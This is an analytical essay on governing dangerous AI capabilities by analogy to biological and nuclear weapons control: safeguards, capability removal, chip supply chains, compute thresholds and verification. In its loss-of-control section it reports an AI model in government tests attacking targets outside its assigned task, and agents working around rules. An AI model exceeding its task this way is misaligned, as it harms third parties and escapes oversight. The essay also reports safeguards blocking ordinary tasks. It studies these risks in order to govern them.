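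The safeguards can also weaken the product on tasks they are not meant to restrict. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. He attributes the gap to cyber safeguards triggered by tasks unrelated to hacking.

How serious that drawback is depends on the alternative. Another commentator, thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, finds the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. But he argues that without these safeguards the public would have had to use the weaker model all the time, instead of in 5 per cent of cases. Most customers therefore still get most of the product's benefits, as long as the classifiers keep working and nobody steals the weights.

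OpenAI made a similar split with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber functions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), that it planned to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

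A sturdier version of the same idea would remove the ability from the public model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes adding small modules to a model and training each mainly on one sensitive subject, such as virology. Removing a module removes most of that ability, so a developer could include it for a trusted laboratory and leave it out for everyone else. One training run produced five versions of the model for a fifth of the cost of training five separate models on filtered data. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters. The researchers tested resistance to fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens, so a determined attacker would probably recover more of the ability than they found.

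### Why hacking is harder to remove than virology

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering works on some things and fails on others. Hazardous scientific knowledge consists of precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its documents. A model trained without those documents cannot easily guess the facts. Rudeness and a willingness to help with harmful requests do not depend on rare facts, and when other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

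Hazardous knowledge is hard to separate cleanly from useful knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes two attempts to keep biology out of a model trained on Wikipedia, the stricter of which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. A developer that sells to hospitals would not want to remove that much. But most customers never ask a chatbot about the details of virology, so removing those details would affect a fairly small group, and developers can serve many of them through vetted access.

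Programming is different because it is a large part of what customers pay for. A programmer who can find a flaw in software can repair it or exploit it, and a model learns both from the same code. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists using filtering to separate offensive from defensive hacking as an unsolved problem. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5.1 let any user search source code for vulnerabilities, although many attacks also begin that way.

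Roland and colleagues also isolated cybersecurity in their module experiment, but they trained that module on research papers about the subject and measured how well the model predicted such papers. Ordinary computer code stayed in the main part of the model. A model could therefore lose much of its knowledge of the papers and still program well enough to attack a computer.

Planning and persuasion are probably harder to remove from a model than hacking. Almost any account of people getting something done teaches a little about planning, and persuasion is part of teaching, advertising, medicine and ordinary conversation. Developers therefore can't remove these skills by deleting a distinct set of documents from the training data, and a model that could do neither would be of little use. They can still block particular uses, such as writing a fraudulent sales script, but they then have to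 judge a user's purpose from what the user types.

### Can a developer remove loss of control?

Separation by purpose and by access both assume that the danger comes from a person. With loss of control, it comes from the system, and the user may be honest. AISI tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra on simulated networks with the cyber classifiers switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs, the model attacked targets outside its task through software those targets relied on. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent. Vetting the customer would not have prevented these attacks, because nobody had asked the model to carry them out.

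Classifiers might have stopped some of them, since a program that watches a model's output can block an attack regardless of who wanted it. But under the two-form arrangement, the less restricted form goes to vetted users, including companies that run critical infrastructure. This reduces misuse, though it also puts that form where an uncontrolled action could do a good deal of damage.

Removing an object does not help much either, because the dangerous ability is close to the one that makes an agent useful. A good agent tries another route when the first one fails, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they rebuilt their message board. A developer would like to keep this persistence and remove only the tendency to break rules. But that tendency is a behaviour rather than a piece of knowledge, and filtering has its weakest record on behaviour. Training may reduce the tendency, but the developer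 would then need to show that it was gone, not just rarer or better hidden.

A more promising approach is to limit what the model can access without changing the model itself. Chan and colleagues recommend that agents working in biology have only the permissions they need, run in isolated environments and wait for a person's approval before any step that affects safety. Break-ins fell a hundredfold under OpenAI's commercial set-up, which suggests that an agent's environment matters a great deal. But withholding any permission also makes the agent less useful.

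Some AI products avoid the risk of acting by themselves because they are not agents. A protein model that predicts the effect of a mutation, for example, has no tools and no task to pursue after it gives its answer. A laboratory can get much of the scientific value of AI from such models, but they are a poor substitute for the agents that leading companies increasingly sell, which can work for hours unattended.

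## Dispersed laboratories and concentrated compute

When a developer cannot remove a hazard from a product, a government can still try to control the inputs needed to make the product. This works best if every maker needs an input that few suppliers can provide. Nuclear weapons fit this description because nobody can build one without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes a large and expensive plant.

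Training a frontier AI model currently takes thousands of advanced chips that only a handful of companies can make. Biological weapons do not depend on any input with so few suppliers.

### What limited past biological programmes

Most pathogens that worry governments occur in nature, so officials cannot lock up the supply as they did with smallpox. Hospitals, universities and vaccine makers all use the relevant equipment, and many people have relevant training. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) cites an estimate that American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022.

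The nearest thing to a chokepoint is the supply of synthetic DNA, which researchers usually order from specialised companies that can check both the order and the customer. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* lists a report in *Science* that the United States has imposed new rules on these orders to deter bioterrorism. But such rules don't affect someone who already has a natural sample.

Most past programmes never produced an effective weapon, which is surprising if the materials are this easy to get. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that success depended on how a programme organised and managed its people, not only on gathering the right information and experts. Much of what these programmes needed was tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain by practice and find hard to write down.

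Her later essay, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, gives a Soviet example. An institute in Russia developed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and detailed instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the site required three additional years of tests, and the result still differed from the original.

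Ouagrham-Gormley thinks no individual can hold all the knowledge a programme needs. Some of it belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Secrecy makes this worse, because people in a covert programme cannot freely share what they learn. She finds the same obstacles in the programmes of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995.

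If she is right, biological attacks are rare partly because of a difficulty that no government created. The BWC and national laws then deserve less credit for that rarity, and anything that removes the difficulty is a serious danger. She doubts that AI will remove it, because a chatbot still gives only written instructions and a beginner cannot tell which of them are wrong. She also thinks that controlling inputs has some use in biology. Export controls force a covert programme to combine equipment from different sources. The equipment may not work well together, which leads to more experiments and exposes gaps in what the programme's staff know.

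### The case against the tacit knowledge barrier

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that tacit knowledge can be put into words. According to the summary in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they break it into separate abilities and argue that an AI model could explain each one.

Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, who bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011. He had no scientific training, but he learned difficult chemistry from the internet and solved problems as they came up. They say his work was more complex than the laboratory work used with animal viruses. They then questioned three AI models from 2024 about producing a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judged the models' guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

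Breivik is a counterexample to the claim that a complicated weapon always needs an organisation. But he made a chemical explosive, and living material is more sensitive to handling and to its surroundings. We also can't infer from one success how many people tried and failed. An expert who finds a model's advice accurate has not shown that a beginner could follow it.

The two sides are partly talking about different weapons. Ouagrham-Gormley's best evidence comes from states that wanted large quantities of a reliable weapon, whereas someone who wants to start an outbreak may need much less. Jia and colleagues, of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, claim that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in weeks without supervision, but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. The protection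 that inexperience gives therefore depends on whether an attacker would run into such failures.

### A trial with 153 beginners

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone attempted five tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus, and had to work out the methods and choose the materials without human help.

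Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks that formed the core of the process, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent. Even that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have made no difference or more than doubled the success rate.

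The trial could easily have missed a large effect because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out getting materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder.

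The models date from mid-2025, which matters because their mistakes seem to explain part of the result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for one of the core tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, of whom 12 succeeded. Many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials, and only 29 used a workable combination and method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 per cent, about twice the rate that the original count implied, so a lack of hands-on skill probably explains fewer of the failures than that count suggested.

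We can't know how many of the others would have failed even with better advice. But choosing materials takes analysis rather than manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with those models.

Computer-based tests show much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The models often did better alone than the beginners using them. METR (2026) notes that o3, an OpenAI model from early 2025, beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet o3 was also available in the trial, so high scores on written questions are poor evidence that beginners will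 succeed in a laboratory. Nor is the trial good evidence that they will keep failing.

### Who makes AI chips

Several companies contribute to making a frontier AI chip. A company such as Nvidia designs the circuits. A factory prints them onto silicon wafers using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which cost well over $100 million each. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data fast enough to keep it busy. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory side by side so that they work as one unit.

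*Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the concentration of suppliers at each step, using an index that adds up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and a company with 90 per cent of a market contributes 8,100.

| Step | Suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, a Dutch company, makes all of them | about 10,000 |
| Making the most advanced processors | 92 per cent in Taiwan, almost all by TSMC | not given |
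| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC has about 90 per cent | 8,100 |
| Finished AI chips | One company sells about 86 per cent | not given |

There are also few buyers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging capacity in 2025 and a similar share, by value, of its high-bandwidth memory.

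*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes using this concentration to track every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to the data centre that installs it. Inspectors would have to watch only a handful of plants. In biology, a similar system would have to cover laboratories, hospitals and universities worldwide, and would still miss pathogens in nature.

The finished chips also end up in very large installations. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) ranks xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so that much power could run about 675,000 of them. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations in a little over four days.

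Governments can control the inputs to frontier AI training as it works today, even though such controls fail in biology. They fail there because the materials are widespread and the equipment is ordinary, and neither is true of frontier training.

But the suppliers are in a few countries, and other countries may not accept their control. American export restrictions already give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain. If it succeeds, there will be more factories to watch, some under a government that may not cooperate. A system that tracked only new chips would also miss those already sold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes locating existing chips too, and warns that this becomes harder the longer governments wait.

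Compute thresholds can also miss specialised biological models. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* explains that a fairly small model trained on good genetic data can design new viruses that infect bacteria, as researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute did with the Evo models. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion units of DNA sequence. Its training took about 2 × 10^24 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per unit, which is about a fiftieth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

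### Matching a frontier model later

Reaching a capability first takes far more compute than reaching it a few years later, because training methods and data keep improving. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs C operations today will need C/g^t operations after t years.

Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is slightly less than a threefold improvement a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months puts the fast end at a little over fivefold, so sixfold is a pessimistic case for anyone relying on compute controls. For a capability that needs 10^26 operations today, the two rates give very different results after four years:

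| | Operations needed | H100s to train it in one year | Price of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | about 8,000 | about $250 million |
| After four years at threefold a year | 10^26/81 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 | about 95 | about $3 million |
| After four years at sixfold a year | 10^26/1,296 ≈ 8 × 10^22 | about 6 | about $200,000 |

The prices are based on 2025 chip costs. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s that year at about $500,000. Newer chips do more computation per dollar, so the real cost would probably fall further.

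Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval for those above 10^22, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about 500 years to complete one of today's training runs of 10^26 operations. If the operations needed for the same capability fell threefold each year, the run would take those chips about six years after four years of progress. If they fell sixfold each year, it would take about five months. The operations needed would drop below the 10^24 ceiling after 4.2 years at the slower rate and 2.6 years at the faster one.

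To slow this down, the proposal also restricts research into better algorithms. These restrictions lack much of the advantage of controlling chips. An idea for a training method needs no rare material and can spread in a conversation, so a government trying to restrict it faces much the same problem as it would with knowledge of biology.

The table may overstate the danger for two reasons. First, researchers need compute to test new methods, so a limit on compute should slow the improvement. Second, the estimates are based mostly on how well models predict text, which may be a poor guide to how cheaply a small group could reproduce a particular dangerous ability. However, even if the best models have moved far ahead by then, that would do little to reduce the danger, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after a better model appears.

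### Open-weight models and running a copy

People who want a capable model rarely have to wait for training to get cheap, because companies with large clusters publish theirs. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. More recent scores suggest a noticeable gap, though a difference in score does not convert directly into months. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in September 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, according to the index's page on that model. SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* that Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro and presented it as the best open-weight model.

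Compute controls can still affect this lag. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, by the estimates that Scher and colleagues use. Only organisations with many chips can do that much training quickly, and a government that controls the chips could set conditions on what they publish, though the conditions would have to apply before publication.

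Once a model has been trained, the compute barrier nearly disappears. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120B to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, such as an H100, although training it on one H100 would have taken about 400 years. Larger models need several chips, but even a limit of 16 chips would let a small company or a criminal group run many of the models already available to download.

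### Training across many sites

Most AI training happens in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly. In ordinary training, each chip works on a share of the text, and the chips combine their adjustments to the weights before taking the next step. Exchanging these adjustments over a typical internet connection would be far too slow.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that lets each site train its own copy of a model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In their tests, it reduced communication between sites about 500-fold. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo and chips on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. The training took about 6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/1,700 of 10^26. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest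 projects of this kind were growing about twentyfold a year but were still around a thousand times smaller than frontier training runs. Large companies can also connect their own data centres with fast private links, as Google did for its first Gemini Ultra model.

Dispersed training could make undeclared work harder to find, but it does not reduce the number of chips a developer needs. A run of 10^26 operations would still occupy about 8,000 H100s for a year, and probably more because dispersed training is somewhat less efficient. Dispersal would therefore weaken searches for unusually large buildings more than it would weaken efforts to track chips from the factory.

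### Nuclear material before release, a pathogen afterwards

The evidence on inputs suggests that AI resembles nuclear material until a model's weights are released, whether by publication or theft, and resembles a pathogen afterward. Selling access to a closed model does not count as release.

The nuclear comparison fits the supply chain well, since training depends on a scarce product from a few expensive plants. It fits less well over time. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough to make a bomb, a figure that depends on physics and hardly changes. If it fell threefold every year, it would be about 300 grams after four years, and inspectors would have to account for quantities they could once ignore. An inventory can also reveal stolen uranium but not stolen model weights, because a thief can copy the weights and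 leave the original in place.

Once a language model's weights are published, they resemble a pathogen in that no authority can collect all the copies. But a pathogen sample is of little use to someone who lacks the skill to work with it. Published weights are harder to contain in this respect, because using them takes less skill. The model can provide instructions for its own setup and do much of the work itself.

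Released AI models are easier to contain than pathogens in one respect: a pathogen multiplies in its host, while every running copy of a model needs a chip. Someone with 16 chips can run far fewer copies than a company with 675,000, so controlling hardware still limits how much people can do with a released model. This limit matters for large hacking campaigns and for agents that copy themselves, but much less for an attacker who needs only a few correct answers.

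The comparison also leaves out the period in which other developers catch up. A model's capabilities can spread even if nobody publishes or steals it, because cheaper training will eventually let others reproduce them. Even perfect security for the weights would only delay the shift from a technology that resembles nuclear material to one that resembles a pathogen. With a worldwide ceiling of 10^24 operations and no slowdown in research, the delay for a capability that needs 10^26 today would be two and a half to just over four years.

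## Hiding a weapons programme and hiding a training run

A ceiling on training compute would be little use if governments could not tell when someone broke it. The BWC has had this problem since it took effect in 1975. The best-documented cases of secret biological weapons work, in the Soviet Union and Iraq, show what a government can conceal and for how long.

A government that cheats may hide a facility, hide forbidden work inside a known one, or give an innocent reason for work that outsiders know about. Satellite pictures can reveal a building, but finding out what happens inside usually takes access or good records. Purpose is the hardest to establish because the evidence is mostly in people's heads and private papers.

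How much an inspector has to find out depends on the rule. Article I of the BWC bans agents according to purpose, so an inspector who knows exactly what a laboratory is growing may still not know whether it is legal. A ceiling on compute can be checked without knowing the purpose, because a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations breaks a limit of 10^26 whatever the developer wanted the model for. AI is therefore easier to verify in one respect, but only under rules about quantities. If a treaty forbade training models to attack power grids, inspectors would again have to establish purpose.

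### The Soviet programme

Soon after signing the BWC, the Soviet leadership greatly expanded its biological weapons work. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that presented itself as a civilian drug and vaccine organisation and did make some medical products. The armed forces also kept their own sites.

Many of these buildings were not secret. American analysts had suspected several military sites since the 1970s, partly from satellite pictures. But a guarded compound with laboratories could also be used for vaccine research or lawful defensive work, and analysts could not tell the difference from the pictures.

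In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten infected meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980 and did not believe the answer, but could not disprove it. Livestock catch anthrax naturally, and Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had argued against the American programme, found the Soviet account plausible when he studied the case in the 1980s.

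Two local pathologists had kept notes and tissue samples from the autopsies. After the Soviet Union collapsed, they published evidence that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. Meselson's team visited the city in 1992 and 1993 and worked out where the victims had been in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip south of the military site, downwind of it on 2 April. The outbreak had been public knowledge for more than a decade, but proving its cause required access to the city and help from doctors and bereaved families.

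Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described a programme much larger than Western governments had suspected. Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites. The visitors saw things that made little sense given the sites' stated purposes, but their hosts refused some requests and admitted nothing.

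In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and Russia acknowledged in its annual BWC declaration that offensive work had continued until that March. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States the same year and described the programme. Russia has still not opened its military biological sites to foreign visitors, and the US government still accuses it of having an offensive programme.

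The Soviet government failed to hide many of its facilities, but for about 15 years it hid the work done there and its purpose. An accident raised suspicion, defectors explained the work, and a new government confirmed it.

### Iraq under inspection

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and sent inspectors who could go almost anywhere in the country. No party to the BWC has accepted inspections like these under the treaty. Iraq first said it had no biological weapons programme, then said it had done a little defensive research.

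Iraq's main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, survived the war because the coalition's planners did not know what it was. Inspectors visited within months, and Iraqi officials told them the factory made animal feed. The inspectors needed almost four more years to establish that it had made biological weapons agents.

The UN inspectors' best evidence came from trade records. Foreign suppliers disclosed that Iraq had bought tens of tonnes of a nutrient for growing bacteria, many times what its hospitals could use, and Iraqi officials could not explain where much of it had gone. On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons. In August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials expected him to talk, so they admitted that Iraq had put the agents into weapons and led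 inspectors to a large store of documents on a chicken farm. The inspectors had the Al Hakam plant demolished in 1996.

Inspectors in Iraq compared what the country had acquired with what it could account for, and the same method would suit AI chips. The method works when a few suppliers keep records and are willing to share them, and when the amount involved is too large to have an innocent explanation. Both conditions are more likely to hold for frontier AI, with its concentrated chip supply chain, than for most biological work. But the inspectors had powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country, and nobody is in a position to impose such powers on the United States or China.

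Even with those powers, the inspectors couldn't confirm that the weapons were gone. Iraq claimed to have destroyed them secretly in 1991 but had few records to prove it. American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that this claim was essentially true.

### The verification talks, 1991 to 2001

In September 1991, the parties to the BWC asked a group of experts whether verification was technically possible. The experts examined 21 measures, including satellite pictures and inspections, and reported in 1993 that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could help. The parties then created an Ad Hoc Group, which began negotiating a binding protocol in 1995. Progress was slow. At a session in March 1997, the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) had 38 working papers to consider and reported that the structure of the agreement still needed discussion.

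By the spring of 2001, the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a complete draft. Under it, governments would have declared their most relevant sites, including some that worked on biodefence. A new organisation would have visited a selection of these sites to check the declarations, and any party could have asked for an investigation of a suspected violation.

The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001 and said that no rewording could save it. American officials gave three main objections:

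- It would not catch cheats, who could work at an undeclared site or claim a peaceful purpose at a declared one.
- Visits would put at risk the trade secrets of American companies and details of biodefence work that an enemy could use.
- It would weaken export controls, because importing states could use the protocol to challenge refusals.

The objections about cheating and about secrets were hard to satisfy together, because inspections strict enough to catch cheats also expose unrelated secrets. This conflict is behind Volpe's "dead zone". The United States thought the draft allowed enough access to be harmful but not enough to be useful.

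Supporters of the protocol replied that it did not have to prove compliance. A government hiding a weapons programme would have to declare its sites, receive visitors and maintain a false story for years, and each new document would be another chance to contradict itself. Iraq is some evidence for this, because its officials gave an explanation for Al Hakam that they eventually could not reconcile with the import records. But the protocol's visitors would have had much weaker powers than the inspectors in Iraq, and might never have seen such records.

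Other governments had also made agreement difficult. Several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen export controls. Russia wanted lists of agents and threshold quantities, which others feared would undermine the general-purpose criterion. Still, such disputes are normal in a negotiation, and it was the American refusal that stopped the talks. In December 2001, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year without agreement.

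### The BWC working group and the American AI proposal

Verification returned to the formal agenda only in 2022. The parties gave a new working group a mandate that covers "possible legally-binding measures", as quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August 2026 that this had broken a 21-year deadlock. He also warned that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding", according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

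In August, delegates argued over the agenda of a further group on verification. Under a compromise recorded in a United Nations transcript, the group would discuss prohibited activities, agents and toxins (including their quantities), equipment, and means of delivery. Delegates accepted nearly all of this section of the report, but only provisionally, so no government has to stand by what it accepted if the whole report fails. The American delegation also questioned the phrase "legally-binding", according to CBW Events, although the phrase comes from the mandate that all parties agreed to in 2022. The outcome depends on the December session.

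In September 2025, President Trump proposed a different approach, telling the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He gave few details. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* considers what such a system could do within the existing treaty, without inspections.

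AI could read the parties' annual declarations in any language, compare them with budgets, purchases, patents and scientific papers, and point out omissions and sudden changes, such as a laboratory that stops publishing. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb after he noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. Human analysts would check each clue, and governments could then ask one another for an explanation through the treaty's consultation procedure. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests a voluntary one-year trial and stresses that AI should not decide who has broken the treaty.

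However, a system that used only public declarations would have them from 39 of the treaty's 189 parties, or about a fifth. In the year the article considers, 113 parties submitted declarations, but 74 of them restricted access. The system would also raise more questions about open countries than secretive ones, because open countries publish more material that it could misread.

Most importantly, the proposal does not address the difficulty that ended the talks in 2001. Software that compares documents can find inconsistencies, but a government that hides the activity inside a laboratory will also write the documents to match. In Iraq, the revealing records came from foreign suppliers, and inspectors were in the country to demand an explanation. An AI system might find a similar discrepancy sooner, but someone would still need access to the site to find out what it meant.

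### Finding a data centre

A large AI data centre is much easier to recognise from above than a biological laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what analysts look for, including very large flat-roofed halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment. A series of pictures can also show how construction is progressing. At sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, pictures showed activity that did not match company announcements. But satellite pictures do not show the chips inside, and they allow only a rough estimate of a site's capacity.

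*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, estimates that outsiders can find data centres down to about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on an ordinary building with the same floor area. At a tenth of that size, the equipment resembles that of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

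Combining these sizes with the H100 speed used earlier shows why the limit matters:

| H100-equivalents at one site | Approximate power | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Chance of finding it from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 4 weeks | 7 hours | Very good, and hard to prevent |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 9 to 10 months | 3 days | Good, unless the owner hides it |
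| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 4 weeks | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 80 years | 9 to 10 months | Close to none |

If the ceiling were 10^26 operations, satellites could find any single site large enough to exceed it within a year. A site that satellites would probably miss could exceed a ceiling of 10^24 in a month. At the rates of progress discussed earlier, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in roughly two and a half to four years. Satellites might therefore provide good warning now but much less by 2030.

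The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which a computer program searched satellite pictures for data centres. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four below. Four is a small number, and intelligence agencies can probably do better than one researcher with public pictures. But the owners in the study were not trying to hide their data centres. If owners did try to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

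Finding a 10-megawatt site also does not show that it is for AI. About 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use that much power, by one estimate, and so do many factories and cryptocurrency mines.

Sales records help fill the gap. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million (78 per cent) of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched only 15 per cent of the chips to particular buildings, but it looked only at large sites for this. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, it attributes 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million untraced. Those chips are probably scattered among many innocent owners. But if a tenth of them were in one place and each performed as well as an H100, they could complete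 a training run of 10^26 operations in four weeks.

A chip agreement has to keep monitored chips from doing forbidden work, keep new chips from going missing, and find chips that are already missing. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that finding missing chips fails first as dangerous models need less compute. Even when a violation takes only a few chips, factories can still count new ones and inspectors can still watch those they know about. But unknown sites get harder to find as they get smaller, because they resemble more of the buildings around them.

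AI training that doesn't need a large site comes closest to being as hard to find as a small biological programme, which satellites have always been nearly useless for detecting. AI is easier to monitor as long as dangerous training needs large sites. This advantage is temporary, so a government that wants to use it has a reason to count existing chips soon.

### Checking what the chips did

The Soviet experience shows the risk of relying on what can be seen from outside a building. Biopreparat's institutes were large and visible, but outsiders didn't know what went on inside. The same problem applies to a data centre with 100,000 chips. It could be used to answer customers' questions, train a permitted model or train a forbidden one, and all three uses look much the same from space.

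Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, set out how governments might prove three claims to one another. One is that they have declared where their chips are. Inspectors could start checking this immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Chips might later report their own location. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret sites, because such sites may be hard to detect and improved methods may let many small sites work together.

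Another claim is that the known chips have not carried out a large training run. A data centre would keep a register of its work, inspectors would confirm parts of it, and the owner would then have to show that too few chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) were left over for such a run. A site with 100,000 H100s has about 876 million chip-hours a year, and a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million. To rule out a run of that size, inspectors would have to account for more than 92 per cent of the year's chip-hours.

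If the ceiling fell to 10^24 operations, a violation would take 0.69 million chip-hours, and inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent. *How to Catch a GPU* is therefore too optimistic about this method when it claims that known chips stay controllable as the ceiling falls. The claim holds better for methods that restrict every chip directly. For instance, inspectors could slow the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can still serve users but cannot efficiently join a large training run. As a last resort, they could cut the power.

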